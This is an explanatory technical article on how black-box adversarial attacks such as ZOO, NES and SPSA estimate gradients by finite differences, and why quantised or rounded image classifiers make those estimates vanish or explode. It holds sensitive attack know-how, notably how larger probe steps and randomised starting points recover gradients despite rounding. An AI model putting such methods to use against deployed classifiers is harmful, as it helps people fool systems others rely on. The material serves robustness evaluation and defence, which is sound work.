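# Finite-difference gradient estimation in black-box attacks on models with quantised or staircase outputs

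## How black-box attacks estimate gradients from queries

In a black-box attack, someone who can send inputs to a machine-learning model and read its outputs, but cannot look inside it, tries to make the model err. Many such attacks estimate slopes. The attacker changes the input slightly, measures how much the output changes, and uses the result to choose the direction of the next change. This works very well on models that compute with finely graded numbers. However, many models on phones and microcontrollers round their numbers to save memory and energy, so a small change to the input can leave the output exactly the same. The attack then stalls, and the attacker cannot tell from this alone whether the model is hard to fool or the input changes were too small.

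### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

An adversarial example is an input that closely resembles an ordinary one but that the model misclassifies. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, similarly requires that the altered sample stay close to the original by some measure of distance and that the prediction change as the attacker chooses. A common measure is the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm), which the attack must keep below a limit ε, the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, a typical budget is 8/255, or about 0.031 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Other attacks set no fixed limit and look for the smallest change that alters the label, which is how *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) states the problem in general. An attack is targeted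 if it has to produce one particular wrong class, and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

To search for such an input, the attacker needs a number that falls as the attack gets closer to success. A common choice is the margin loss:

J(x) = Z_y(x) − max_{j≠y} Z_j(x)

Here y is the original class and Z_j is the model's logit for class j, the raw score before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If a photograph of a cat gets a logit of 4.1 for "cat", 3.6 for "dog" and less for everything else, its margin loss is 0.5. The attack succeeds once the loss falls below zero, because "cat" is then no longer the top class. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, prefer this loss because logits respond more linearly to the input than probabilities do. An attacker who has the gradient of J, meaning its slope with respect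 to every pixel value, can reduce the loss by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step against the gradient and clips the result back into the budget.

How an attacker gets the gradient depends on their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the architecture and weights and computes the gradient by backpropagation. A score-based attacker sees the class scores or probabilities for any input they submit, while a label-only attacker sees just the predicted class. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives real examples of the last two kinds of access. Google Cloud Vision returned confidence scores for some top labels, and Google Photos attached labels without any scores. One image-screening service discussed in the paper charged upwards of $2.40 per 1,000 queries, so an attack with a million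 queries would have cost about $2,400. The paper's targeted attack on a classifier for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, needed a median of 11,550 queries with full scores and 2.7 million with labels alone.

The terms "black-box" and "gray-box" are not used consistently. NIST counts both kinds of query access as black-box and reserves "gray-box" for partial knowledge of the system, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) note in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* that some researchers also use "grey-box" depending on how much a query returns.

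### Finite differences and what they cost

A score-based attacker cannot run backpropagation but can approximate each slope from two outputs. The forward difference compares the original input with a shifted one:

∂f/∂x_i ≈ (f(x + h·e_i) − f(x)) / h

The symmetric difference shifts the input both ways:

∂f/∂x_i ≈ (f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i)) / 2h

In both, f is the loss, e_i is a vector with a one in position i and zeros elsewhere, and h is the probe step, which is how far the attacker moves the input to take one measurement. The probe step is much smaller than the budget ε, which limits the total change in the finished adversarial example.

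For an input with d values, estimating a full gradient takes 2d queries with symmetric differences. Forward differences take only d + 1, because every coordinate can share the query at x. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so one symmetric gradient takes 6,144 queries. For Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with inputs of 299 by 299 pixels, it takes 536,406. An attack may need hundreds of gradients.

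The step size h has to be tuned. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, observe that a smaller step gives a more accurate estimate but a less reliable one, because of limited precision and noise. They also found that an attack can still succeed with a very poor estimate. In a one-step attack on ImageNet images, they set a random 20% of the gradient's signs correctly and the rest at random, and the classifier still got more than 60% of the images wrong. An estimate of exactly zero, however, gives the attacker no sign to follow.

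### ZOO: one pixel value at a time

The attack that brought finite differences into common use against neural networks is ZOO, short for zeroth order optimization, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, built on an earlier white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner. It minimises the squared Euclidean distance from the original image plus a constant c times a loss, and the loss uses only the model's output probabilities F:

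f(x) = max{ log F_y(x) − max_{j≠y} log F_j(x), −κ }

This is the untargeted version. Chen and colleagues set κ to zero in most of their experiments, so the loss stops falling once the attack has succeeded. They take logarithms because a well-trained network often puts nearly all its probability on one class, which would mask changes in the others. Taking logs also cancels the total by which softmax divides every class, so log F_y − log F_j equals Z_y − Z_j. An attacker who sees the probabilities at full precision can therefore compute the margin loss on the logits without access to the logits.

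The attack then repeats a short loop:

1. Pick a coordinate i at random, that is, one colour value of one pixel.
2. Query the model at x + h·e_i and x − h·e_i, with h = 0.0001, and compute the symmetric difference.
3. Feed the estimate to Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past slopes and of their squares, and move the coordinate by the ratio Adam returns.

In practice, ZOO handles 128 coordinates per round, which takes 256 queries. Attacks on CIFAR-10 ran for up to 1,000 rounds for each trial value of c, and a binary search tried up to nine values, so an attack could use at most about 2.3 million queries per image. For ImageNet, ZOO used shortcuts such as searching for a coarse 32 by 32 perturbation and enlarging it, and sampling important pixels more often.

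Adam divides each step by the typical size of the slope. On a coordinate's first update, the size cancels, so the coordinate moves by the learning rate, 0.01 on CIFAR-10, whether the estimated slope was 2 or 200. If the estimate is zero, the coordinate does not move.

The tiny probe step did no harm on ordinary full-precision networks. ZOO fooled the CIFAR-10 model on every image in the untargeted test, with an average distortion of 0.200, against 0.180 for the white-box attack it is based on. An early problem appeared on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with many pixels at pure black or white. Chen and colleagues first passed pixel values through a tanh function to keep them in range, but limited numerical accuracy made the estimated gradients vanish near the ends of the range. They dropped the function for MNIST and clipped the pixels instead.

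### NES and SPSA: all pixels at once

Probing one coordinate at a time is slow, and two attacks from 2018 probe along random directions instead. Both draw random vectors u_1, …, u_m, each with an entry for every pixel value, and average:

g = (1/m) · Σ_k [ (f(x + h·u_k) − f(x − h·u_k)) / 2h ] · u_k

Each bracket approximates the slope of f along u_k, which is the inner product of u_k with the gradient. Multiplying this slope by u_k gives a vector. Any one such vector is mostly noise, but if the entries of u_k are independent with mean zero and variance one, the noise averages out and the expected vector is approximately the gradient when f is smooth and h is small.

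NES, or natural evolution strategies, draws the entries of each probe direction from a normal distribution. Ilyas and colleagues used a probe step of 0.001 and 50 probes per estimate, arranged in mirrored pairs, and used only the sign of the estimate to update the image. With a perturbation budget of 0.05, they reached the chosen target class on 99.2% of 1,000 ImageNet images. Their derivation also shows that NES estimates the slope of the average loss over random points near x. This average can have a slope even where f itself is flat.

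Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) is an older optimisation method that Uesato and colleagues turned into an attack. Each entry of its directions is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so every pixel value moves by exactly h. Uesato and colleagues favoured reliability over fewer queries, setting h = 0.01 and averaging 8,192 directions for each update.

The choice between normal and ±1 directions hardly matters on full-precision models. Hayes (2018), in *A Note on Hyperparameters in Black-Box Adversarial Examples*, tested both, along with uniform random directions, on 1,000 ImageNet-like images. With symmetric differences, each reached 100% success at probe steps of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. One-sided SPSA succeeded on only 9.88% of images at a step of 0.01, but on 99.89% at 0.0001. On a smooth model, a tiny probe step did no harm and was sometimes essential, which helps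 explain why attackers got used to it.

Random-direction probes move the image further than ZOO probes do. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by h shifts the image by about 55h in Euclidean distance, while a ZOO probe shifts it by h. Uesato and colleagues compared SPSA, NES and ZOO on a full-precision ImageNet model, using equal numbers of difference estimates per update. With 256 estimates, the model's accuracy was 29% under SPSA, 30% under NES and 72% under ZOO. With 8,192, it was 0%, 0% and 10%. ZOO was therefore less efficient than the other two attacks even without quantisation.

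### Quantisation and the four places it can occur

Quantisation restricts numbers to a fixed set of levels. A widely used rule comes from Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *DoReFa-Net*, a method for training networks with very short numbers. For a value x between 0 and 1 and n bits,

Q(x, n) = round((2^n − 1)·x) / (2^n − 1)

With n = 2 bits, there are four levels: 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. An input of 0.40 is multiplied by 3 to give 1.2, rounded to 1, then divided by 3 to give 0.333. An input of 0.49 also gives 0.333, but 0.51 gives 0.667. The gap between neighbouring levels, the quantisation step Δ, is 1/(2^n − 1), so 8 bits give 256 levels with a gap of 1/255, or about 0.0039. A plot of Q against x is a staircase, flat almost everywhere with jumps between levels.

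What this does to an attacker depends on where in the model the rounding takes place.

The input may be rounded before it reaches the model. Ordinary image files store 8-bit pixel values, and ZOO's probe step of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one level. If the attacker has to submit such a file, the two probes will usually round to the same image.

Rounding the weights, the constants learned in training, is much less of an obstacle. It happens once, before any query, and slightly changes the function the model computes. In a standard network that function is still continuous, and an attacker can still measure its slopes.

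Rounding the activations, the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer, makes the model itself a staircase function. Activations depend on the input and are rounded on every query, so everything computed from the rounded values stays constant until some activation crosses into the next level. Zhou and colleagues usually leave the last layer at full precision, and Bernhard and colleagues always do, so a query may return a score with many decimal places even where the function is flat around the input.

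Finally, a service can round the output, for example by reporting probabilities to two decimal places. The network itself may be smooth, but the attacker can only compute differences between the rounded values.

### Two queries with the same score

A toy model shows the difficulty. Suppose one pixel value x feeds one activation, a = 0.8x, which the model rounds to 8 bits, and that the margin loss is f = 3·Q(a, 8) − 1.15. At x = 0.5 the activation is 0.4, which is level 102 of 255, and the loss is 0.05. The attacker now probes with ZOO's step of 0.0001:

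| Query | Activation × 255 | Rounded level | Loss with rounding | Loss without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.5001 | 102.02 | 102 | 0.05 | 0.05024 |
| x = 0.4999 | 101.98 | 102 | 0.05 | 0.04976 |

Without rounding, the difference is 0.00048, and dividing by 0.0002 gives the correct slope of 2.4. With rounding, the difference and the estimate are both zero. If the two probes had fallen on either side of a jump, the estimate would have been far too large. The model is still easy to fool, because lowering x by 0.023 to 0.477 takes the activation to level 97 and the loss to about −0.009, and this change is within the usual budget of 8/255 (about 0.031).

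Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though misclassified inputs lie nearby. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference. They found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking, and they broke six of those completely. They use the term "shattered gradients" for cases where a non-differentiable operation, such as rounding, makes the gradient nonexistent or wrong. Designers can cause this unintentionally, because they usually quantise a model to make it smaller.

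The same flatness would prevent a quantised network from being trained, because training needs gradients. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which rounds as normal when computing the output but treats the rounding as if it had slope one when computing gradients. In the toy model, the chain rule then gives 3 × 1 × 0.8 = 2.4, the slope that the two queries did not detect. A white-box attacker can use the same method, as Athalye and colleagues did against defences that pass the image through a non-differentiable filter. A score-based attacker cannot, because the method requires backpropagation through the model.

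## What a finite difference measures on a staircase function

In the toy model above, two queries gave an estimated slope of zero, although the slope without rounding was 2.4. How often this happens depends mainly on the size of the unrounded change in output between the two queries, relative to the quantisation step Δ. This is easiest to work out when the model is smooth and a service rounds its score just before returning it. Rounding inside the network follows the same logic but gives less regular results.

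### The possible estimates and their largest error

Let g be the score before rounding. Suppose that near the current input g is linear in the pixel value that the attacker is probing, with slope s. The service returns the nearest multiple of Δ:

f(x) = Δ · round(g(x) / Δ)

Both outputs in a symmetric difference are multiples of Δ, so they differ by kΔ for some whole number k. Dividing by the distance between the probes gives

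estimate = k · Δ/(2h)

The attacker's gradient estimate can only be an integer multiple of Δ/(2h). Halving the probe step h doubles the gaps between these values, so a smaller step makes the estimate coarser.

Rounding changes each of the two outputs by at most Δ/2. In the worst case one output is too high and the other too low, and their difference is off by Δ. After division by 2h:

|estimate − s| ≤ Δ/(2h)

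This is measurement error, the part of a finite difference's error that comes from inexact outputs. The other part, truncation error, comes from the function's curvature and is zero here because g is linear. On a curved function, truncation error grows with h, so the best probe step is a compromise between the two errors.

The bound also appears in published work. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, state it for networks with rounded outputs, provided that the network is linear between the two probes. A more general version comes from optimisation theory. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, give this limit for the error of a whole gradient with d entries:

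√d · M·h²/6 + √d · ε/h

Here ε is the largest error in any single output (not the perturbation budget), and M bounds how fast the function's curvature can change. Setting d = 1, M = 0 and ε = Δ/2 gives Δ/(2h) again. The theorem does not require the errors to be random, so it covers rounding, which is deterministic. The corresponding theorem for forward differences gives Δ/h, twice as much, because the two queries are h apart instead of 2h.

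Marchetti and Bonvin (2025), in *Interpolation-Based Gradient-Error Bounds for Use in Derivative-Free Optimization of Noisy Functions*, compared several worst-case limits on gradient error and found that the strict ones tend to be overly conservative. For a single rounded score, however, a short calculation gives the probability of every possible estimate.

### How often the estimate is zero

Define

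r = 2h|s| / Δ

The quantity r is the size of the change in the unrounded score between the two probes, measured in quantisation steps. Rounding switches from one level to the next at thresholds spaced Δ apart, and k is the number of thresholds between the two unrounded scores, which differ by rΔ.

If r is below 1, the interval is too short to contain two thresholds. The attacker does not know where the score lies relative to the thresholds, so it is reasonable to treat the position as uniformly random. The interval then contains a threshold with probability r, and there are two possible results:

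- With probability 1 − r, both outputs are the same and the estimate is zero.
- With probability r, the outputs differ by one level. The estimate has the sign of s and the size Δ/(2h), which equals |s|/r, so it is 1/r times too large.

The mean and variance follow directly:

mean = (1 − r)·0 + r·(s/r) = s

variance = r·(s/r)² − s² = |s|Δ/(2h) − s²

The estimate is correct on average however small the probe step h is, but its variance grows roughly as 1/h.

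When r is at least 1, the estimate is never zero and always has the right sign. The count k is then r rounded either up or down, so the estimate is exact if r is a whole number.

The table gives example results for four probe steps on a score with a true slope of 0.5, rounded to multiples of 1/256. The first three steps are those of ZOO, NES and SPSA.

| Probe step h | r | Possible estimates (true slope 0.5) | Largest possible error, Δ/(2h) |
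|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0256 | 0 (97.4%) or 19.5 (2.6%) | 19.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.256 | 0 (74.4%) or 1.95 (25.6%) | 1.95 |
| 0.01 | 2.56 | 0.39 (44%) or 0.59 (56%) | 0.195 |
| 0.05 | 12.8 | 0.47 (20%) or 0.51 (80%) | 0.039 |

With ZOO's step, about 2.6% of the estimates are non-zero, and those are about 39 times too large. With a step of 0.05, the error is at most 0.039, or about 8% of the slope, and the actual estimate is either 6% too low or 2% too high. A step of 0.05 is larger than the common perturbation budget of 8/255, but the budget does not apply to queries.

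The attacker can bound the error of an estimate without knowing the true slope. If the two outputs differ by k levels, the error is at most 1/k of the estimate. Noman and colleagues' attack widens its probe until the outputs differ by a target of 64 levels, which limits the error to about 1.5%.

When r is small, the estimate can be either zero or too large in magnitude, and the zeros do more harm. A non-zero estimate from a single rounded score still has the right sign, and ZOO's optimiser uses only the sign on a coordinate's first update.

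### Repeating a query and moving the starting point

Averaging repeated measurements, a common remedy for noise, does not help here because the model is deterministic and returns the same rounded score each time it gets the same input. If the measured difference is zero, the average over a thousand repetitions is also zero. *Estimation from Quantized Gaussian Measurements* (Rapp, Dawson and Goyal, 2018) describes the same problem in measuring instruments. When the natural noise is much smaller than the quantisation step, the samples are almost always identical, so their mean gives no more information than a single sample.

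Engineers solve this by dithering, which means adding a small random signal before rounding. Suppose the true value is 0.3 of a step above some level. Rounding alone always returns that level. Adding a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 steps first makes the result round up to the next level 30% of the time. Averaging many such results gives 0.3 of a step above the lower level, which can't be recovered from a single rounded result.

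Xu and Jacques (2018), in *Quantized Compressive Sensing with RIP Matrices*, prove the general result that a uniformly dithered value, once rounded, has the original value as its mean, because it rounds up with a probability equal to its fractional part. Applying this to both probes and subtracting gives another proof that the mean estimate equals the slope.

The average error depends on the width of the random signal. *Quantization and Dither* (Lipshitz, Wannamaker and Vanderkooy, 1992), a survey of the theory for digital audio, shows that uniform dither one step wide removes the average error for every input. Uniform dither whose width is not a whole number of steps leaves an error that depends on the input. Even with the correct width, the variance of the result depends on the input, just as the variance of the slope estimate above depends on s.

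An attacker cannot add anything to the score before the service rounds it, but can get the same effect by moving the starting point. The attacker draws a random offset v, measures the difference in score between x + v + h and x + v − h along the chosen coordinate, and averages over many offsets. The offsets can also change other pixel values, as long as g stays linear over their range. That range must be wide enough to move the unrounded score by at least one full step. With a slope of 0.5, this requires a range of 0.0078 in the probed pixel value, which is 78 times ZOO's probe step.

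With dithering at this probe step, the variance is about 9.5, so reducing the typical error to a tenth of the slope takes about 3,800 random starting points, or 7,600 queries, for one pixel value. Using the same range for the probe itself takes far fewer queries. Two queries 0.0078 apart always differ by one full level, and the pair with h = 0.05 is accurate to within 8%.

Moving the starting point also matters because all one-pixel probes of an image start from the same unrounded score, and so from the same position between two thresholds. If the nearest threshold is a distance q away, probing pixel value i gives a non-zero estimate only if h|s_i| is at least q. Suppose that every slope in the example is 0.5 or smaller. Then an image whose score is more than 0.00005 from the nearest threshold gives an estimate of zero for all 3,072 pixel values. At least 97.4% of positions are that far from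 a threshold.

When all the estimates are zero, ZOO has no gradient to follow. Its loss also includes the distance from the original image, but this is at its minimum at the start, so it does not move the image either. The next round starts from the same image and returns the same zeros. The estimates are correct on average over many images, but the attack never changes most individual images.

### Why one-pixel probes suffer most

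NES and SPSA change all pixel values at once, which moves the score much further. With SPSA's random shifts of +h or −h, the unrounded score changes between the two probes by

2h · (±s_1 ± s_2 ± … ± s_d)

The signs are random, so the terms partly cancel. The typical size of the sum (its root mean square) is √(s_1² + … + s_d²). If all slopes have a similar size s, this is √d · |s|, so the score typically moves √d times as far as it does for a one-pixel probe with the same h.

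For a CIFAR-10 image, √3,072 is about 55. In the example, where every slope is 0.5 in size and the step is ZOO's 0.0001, r rises from 0.0256 for a one-pixel probe to typically 1.4 for a random direction. If we treat the sum as normally distributed, about 73% of random directions give a non-zero difference, compared with 2.6% of one-pixel probes. The error in the measured slope along the direction is still at most 19.5. But each single-direction estimate already contains noise of about 28 per pixel value from the other 3,071 coordinates, and the attack averages over many directions.

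Random directions also help when the attacker always probes around the same image, because the score moves by a different amount for each direction, so some probes cross a threshold and others do not. If the entries of the directions come from a normal distribution, as in NES, the average points exactly along the gradient of g, because the rounded difference depends only on the direction's component along the gradient, and the remaining components are independent of it and average to zero. The length of the average can be wrong, but NES uses only the signs of its entries.

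The factor of √d assumes that the slopes are of similar size and that both methods use the same h. If a few pixel values account for most of the gradient, a one-pixel probe of one of them moves the score almost as far. A one-pixel attacker can also make up the difference by using a step 55 times larger, here about 0.0055. Berahas and colleagues found that methods with random directions can need significantly more samples than ordinary finite differences when the aim is accurate gradients and each method can use a suitable step.

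In practice, SPSA's probe often moves the score much more than 55 times as far as ZOO's, because the attacks also use different probe steps. Bernhard and colleagues ran SPSA with a step of 0.01, a hundred times ZOO's original step, which combined with the factor of 55 moves the score about 5,500 times as far. If SPSA succeeds on a quantised model and ZOO fails, the comparison alone does not show how much of the difference comes from the search method and how much from the probe size.

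### Estimates that explode as well as vanish

The calculation for a single rounded score needs a correction for the margin loss, which subtracts one score from another. If the service rounds each score separately, both rounding errors enter the difference, and the largest possible error doubles to Δ/h. The sign of a non-zero difference is also no longer reliable. Suppose raising a pixel value increases the "cat" score with slope 0.75 and the "dog" score with slope 0.25, so the margin has slope 0.5. At a small probe step, three quarters of the non-zero differences come from a jump in "cat" and have the right sign. The rest come from a jump in "dog" and have the wrong sign.

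Rounding inside the network involves thousands of such staircases instead of two. In the simplest case, a score is a weighted sum of rounded activations:

f(x) = Σ_i w_i · Q(a_i(x))

If the activations have a quantisation step δ, the score jumps by w_i · δ whenever activation a_i moves up one level. The jumps have different heights because the weights differ, and they occur at irregular places because each activation has its own thresholds. In a deeper network, the height also depends on the later layers. A jump in an early layer may disappear because it is too small to change any rounded value in the next layer, or it may push several activations over their thresholds at once.

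The score need not lie on a regular grid, because the final layer usually keeps full-precision weights. In Bernhard and colleagues' networks, this layer combines 1,024 rounded activations, which would have 2^1,024 possible combinations even if each could take only two values.

Let J be the total of all jumps between the two probes. The finite difference is then

estimate = J/(2h)

If the probes cross no threshold, J and the estimate are both zero. If they cross one, J does not shrink as the probes move closer together, so dividing it by a small 2h gives a very large estimate. In the toy model, one level of the 8-bit activation changes the loss by 3/255, or about 0.0118. With h = 0.0001, crossing a threshold gives an estimate of 58.8 instead of 2.4. If the activation had only 2 bits, the jump would be 1 and the estimate 5,000, but fewer than one probe in 2,000 would cross a threshold.

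Bernhard and colleagues give the same explanation for ZOO's failures on networks with rounded activations: a small change either leaves every activation at its level, making the estimate zero, or moves an activation to another level, making the estimate very large. They inferred this from how often the attacks succeeded and how much they distorted the images. This indirect evidence fits the calculation, but it does not show how many estimates were zero and how many were too large.

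Exploding estimates can do more harm inside a network than with a single rounded score. Their signs can be wrong, because one activation may cross a threshold while others that push the loss the opposite way do not. Their sizes also vary with the weights, and one very large estimate shrinks Adam's later steps in that coordinate for some time. A wider probe helps with both the signs and the sizes, because it crosses many thresholds and each jump matters less.

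Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking TinyML* that the derivative of a staircase is zero on the flat parts and undefined at the jumps. A finite difference instead compares two separate points, so it can recover the overall slope of the staircase if the points are far enough apart.

### Why rounded weights are different

Rounded weights do not turn the function of the input into a staircase, because they are the same for every query. Suppose the toy model rounds its weight of 0.8 to 3 bits but does not round the activation. The nearest of the eight levels is 6/7, or about 0.857, so the slope of the loss becomes 3 × 0.857 = 2.57 instead of 2.4. A probe with h = 0.0001 measures 2.57, apart from tiny floating-point errors. This is the correct slope for the model the attacker is querying, although it is 7% larger than the original model's slope.

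Bernhard and colleagues saw no sign of flat stretches or sharp jumps in networks where they had rounded only the weights. Noman and colleagues directly compared rounding outputs with rounding weights, using a different kind of attack that recovers a network's weights from very small finite differences. Rounding the outputs to multiples of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ made this attack fail in all nine runs. When they rounded the weights instead, the attack almost always succeeded at 16 bits and broke down only at 8 bits.

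## Limits set by number formats, input grids and step size

Computers store every number with a limited number of digits, so even a model that nobody has deliberately quantised is a staircase function if the probes are close enough together. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the stairs are too small to affect most attacks. Shorter number formats make them much larger. Image files also store pixel values on a grid, and rounding to that grid can erase a probe before it reaches the model.

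### Floating-point spacing and cancellation

A floating-point number consists of a sign, a power of two and a fixed number of binary digits, the mantissa. The standard 32-bit format, float32, stores 23 mantissa bits. Float16 stores 10, and bfloat16, a 16-bit format with the same range as float32, stores 7. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring numbers are about 0.00000012 apart in float32, 0.001 in float16 and 0.008 in bfloat16. The gap doubles at every power of two, so around a logit of 4.1 it is 0.0039 in float16 and 0.031 in bfloat16.

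Finite differences are sensitive to these gaps because they subtract two nearly equal numbers. Suppose an output near 4.1 has a slope of 2.4, as in the toy model. ZOO's probe step of 0.0001 then changes the output by 0.00048 between the two queries. In float32, this change is about 1,000 gaps wide, and the estimate is off by at most 0.1%. In float16, it is about an eighth of a gap, so 88% of estimates are zero. In bfloat16, 98% are zero. The subtraction itself adds no error, but it removes the leading digits that the two outputs share and leaves the last few, which rounding has corrupted, an effect called cancellation. Estimates are worse for real networks than in this example because real networks round in every layer, not only at the end.

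Rounding causes a further problem for probabilities near 0 and 1. In float32, a probability rounds to exactly 1 once the other classes' combined probability falls below about 3 × 10⁻⁸. With two classes, the top probability rounds to 1 when the top logit leads by about 17.3 in float32, 8.3 in float16 or 6.2 in bfloat16. Beyond that point, small changes to the input leave it at exactly 1.

Small probabilities still register changes at much larger leads than probabilities near 1 do, because floating-point numbers are denser near zero. Float32 keeps its full precision down to about 10⁻³⁸, which corresponds to a logit lead of 87. This helps ZOO, whose loss uses logarithms. Once the top probability rounds to 1, its logarithm stays at zero, but the runner-up's logarithm still changes with the input. A service that reports multiples of 1/255 removes this advantage, because at a lead of about 6.2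 the runner-up's probability rounds to 0 and its logarithm is undefined. If the attacker's code adds a small constant to avoid this, the loss is flat.

### The best probe step

The best probe step balances truncation error against measurement error. Let e be the largest error in any one output, which is Δ/2 for rounding. The error of a forward difference is then at most about

|f''|·h/2 + 2e/h

Here f'' is the second derivative of the function without output errors. The first term is truncation error and the second is measurement error. The sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to h is zero, which gives |f''|/2 = 2e/h² and therefore

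h = 2√(e/|f''|)

At this step the two terms are equal and add up to 2√(e·|f''|). For a symmetric difference, the bound of Berahas and colleagues becomes |f'''|·h²/6 + e/h for a single pixel value, and the same calculation gives

h = (3e/|f'''|)^(1/3)

with a total error of 1.5·e/h. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization*, give both formulas and call them near-optimal, since they ignore higher-order terms.

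The table below applies them to four output formats, assuming an output between 1 and 2, second and third derivatives of size 1 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), and a single rounding at the end. Under these assumptions, the best forward step and its error are numerically equal.

| Output format | Output error e | Best forward step, and its error | Best symmetric step | Error at that step | Symmetric error at ZOO's step of 0.0001 |
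|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0.00000006 | 0.00049 | 0.0056 | 0.000016 | 0.0006 |
| float16 | 0.00049 | 0.044 | 0.11 | 0.0064 | 4.9 |
| bfloat16 | 0.0039 | 0.125 | 0.23 | 0.026 | 39 |
| 8-bit (multiples of 1/255) | 0.0020 | 0.089 | 0.18 | 0.016 | 20 |

In float32, ZOO's step of 0.0001 is 56 times smaller than the best step, but the resulting error of 0.0006 is negligible for a slope of around 1. With an 8-bit output, the best step is about 0.18, which is 1,800 times ZOO's step and 18 times the 0.01 that Uesato and colleagues chose for SPSA.

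These figures are only a guide to the order of magnitude, because the curvature of a real network is unknown and varies from pixel to pixel. If the third derivative were 1,000 times larger, the best symmetric step would be ten times smaller and its error ten times larger. The formulas do not apply directly to the many image networks that are piecewise linear. The second derivative of these networks is zero except at kinks, so the truncation error depends on how many kinks lie between the probes.

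Standard numerical software uses a simpler rule, described by Shi, Xuan and colleagues (2021) in *On the Numerical Performance of Derivative-Free Optimization Methods Based on Finite-Difference Approximations*. The step is the square root of the machine precision for forward differences and the cube root for symmetric ones, or about 0.000000015 and 0.000006 in 64-bit arithmetic. The rule worked well on 73 standard test problems without added noise, where an ordinary optimiser with forward differences beat a leading derivative-free method on most problems. The researchers warn that it leads to inefficiency or outright failure with noisier functions. An attacker whose own code runs in 64-bit arithmetic can easily make the mistake of using these steps, but the right step depends on the coarsest rounding anywhere between the probe and the returned score.

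### Finding the step without knowing the curvature

Shi, Xie and colleagues also describe a search that needs the output error e but not the curvature. For forward differences from a point t, it computes a test ratio:

r(h) = |f(t + 4h) − 4f(t + h) + 3f(t)| / 8e

The weights 1, −4 and 3 cancel the function's value and its slope, leaving 6f''h² in the numerator. The ratio is therefore about 3|f''|h²/(4e), and output errors can shift it by at most 1. At the best step it equals 3. The search accepts any ratio between 1.5 and 6:

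1. Start with h = (2/√3)·√e and compute the ratio.
2. If the ratio is below 1.5, output errors dominate and h is too small. Record h as a lower limit.
3. If the ratio is above 6, curvature dominates and h is too large. Record h as an upper limit.
4. If there is no upper limit yet, multiply h by 4. If there is no lower limit yet, divide it by 4. Once there are both, take the midpoint.
5. Repeat until the ratio falls in the accepted range.

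Multiplying the step h by 4 saves queries, because the old f(t + 4h) can be reused as the new f(t + h). The accepted step is between about 0.4 and 1.5 times the best step.

For a score rounded to multiples of 1/255 with a curvature of 1, and ignoring the effect of output errors on the ratio, the search tries steps of 0.051, 0.204, 0.128 and 0.089. These give ratios of 1, 16, 6.25 and 3.1, and the search stops at the fourth step, which is also the best one. However, the second trial needs a query 0.82 away from the starting value, and a mid-grey pixel can't change that much in either direction. An attacker working on images would therefore have to cap the step.

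Shi, Xie and colleagues tested the search on a cosine function with added random noise of sizes from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹, and it found nearly the best step each time. The search depends on a good value for e. If e is too high, the step may be too large, and if e is too low, the step is likely to be too small and the search may never finish. Where the curvature is close to zero, the ratio stays low and h keeps growing until the search reaches its limit of 20 trials. This does little harm, because a large step is right for a nearly linear function.

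Rounded activations cause a more serious failure. The proof that the search ends requires an underlying function whose test ratio changes continuously with h, and a known limit on how far the outputs can differ from that function. The output of a network with rounded activations jumps, so it cannot be the underlying function. The attacker could instead use the unrounded network as the underlying function and treat the effect of rounding as output error, but then the error limit e depends on weights that the attacker cannot see.

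In the toy model, an attacker who sets e from the precision of a returned float32 score uses e = 0.00000006. While all three queries lie on the same flat stretch, the ratio is zero and the step grows. When the farthest query crosses a threshold, the loss jumps by 0.0118, the ratio rises to about 25,000 and the step shrinks. The search converges to h ≈ 0.0006, where the query at t + 4h is at the first threshold. The query at t + h is still on the flat part, so the forward difference is exactly zero, although the overall slope is 2.4.

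Setting e to half a jump, about 0.006, would solve the problem in the toy model. In a real network no single value would work, because jump heights vary. Shi, Xuan and colleagues excluded nonsmooth functions from their study and called robust finite differencing for them an open research question.

### Probes that the input grid erases

A step size that suits the model's output can still be too small for its input. If the attacker has to submit an 8-bit image file, or the model rounds its input to 8 bits, every pixel value becomes a multiple of 1/255. Original images already lie on this grid, so a probe that moves a pixel value by less than half a gap, or 1/510 (about 0.00196), rounds back to where it started, and the model receives the same image twice.

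ZOO's step of 0.0001 is about a twentieth of this limit, so each of its probes from an original image returns a difference of zero, whatever the slope and however precise the score. This is worse than a rounded output, where a few probes still cross a threshold by chance. These zero differences may be one reason ZOO changed no pixel on the 8-bit microcontroller models that Huckelberry and colleagues attacked.

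If the attacker's working copy has moved off the input grid, the two points of a ZOO probe have about a 5% chance of falling on opposite sides of a rounding threshold. When they do, the pixel value changes by a full 1/255 instead of 0.0002, and the gradient estimate is about 20 times too large.

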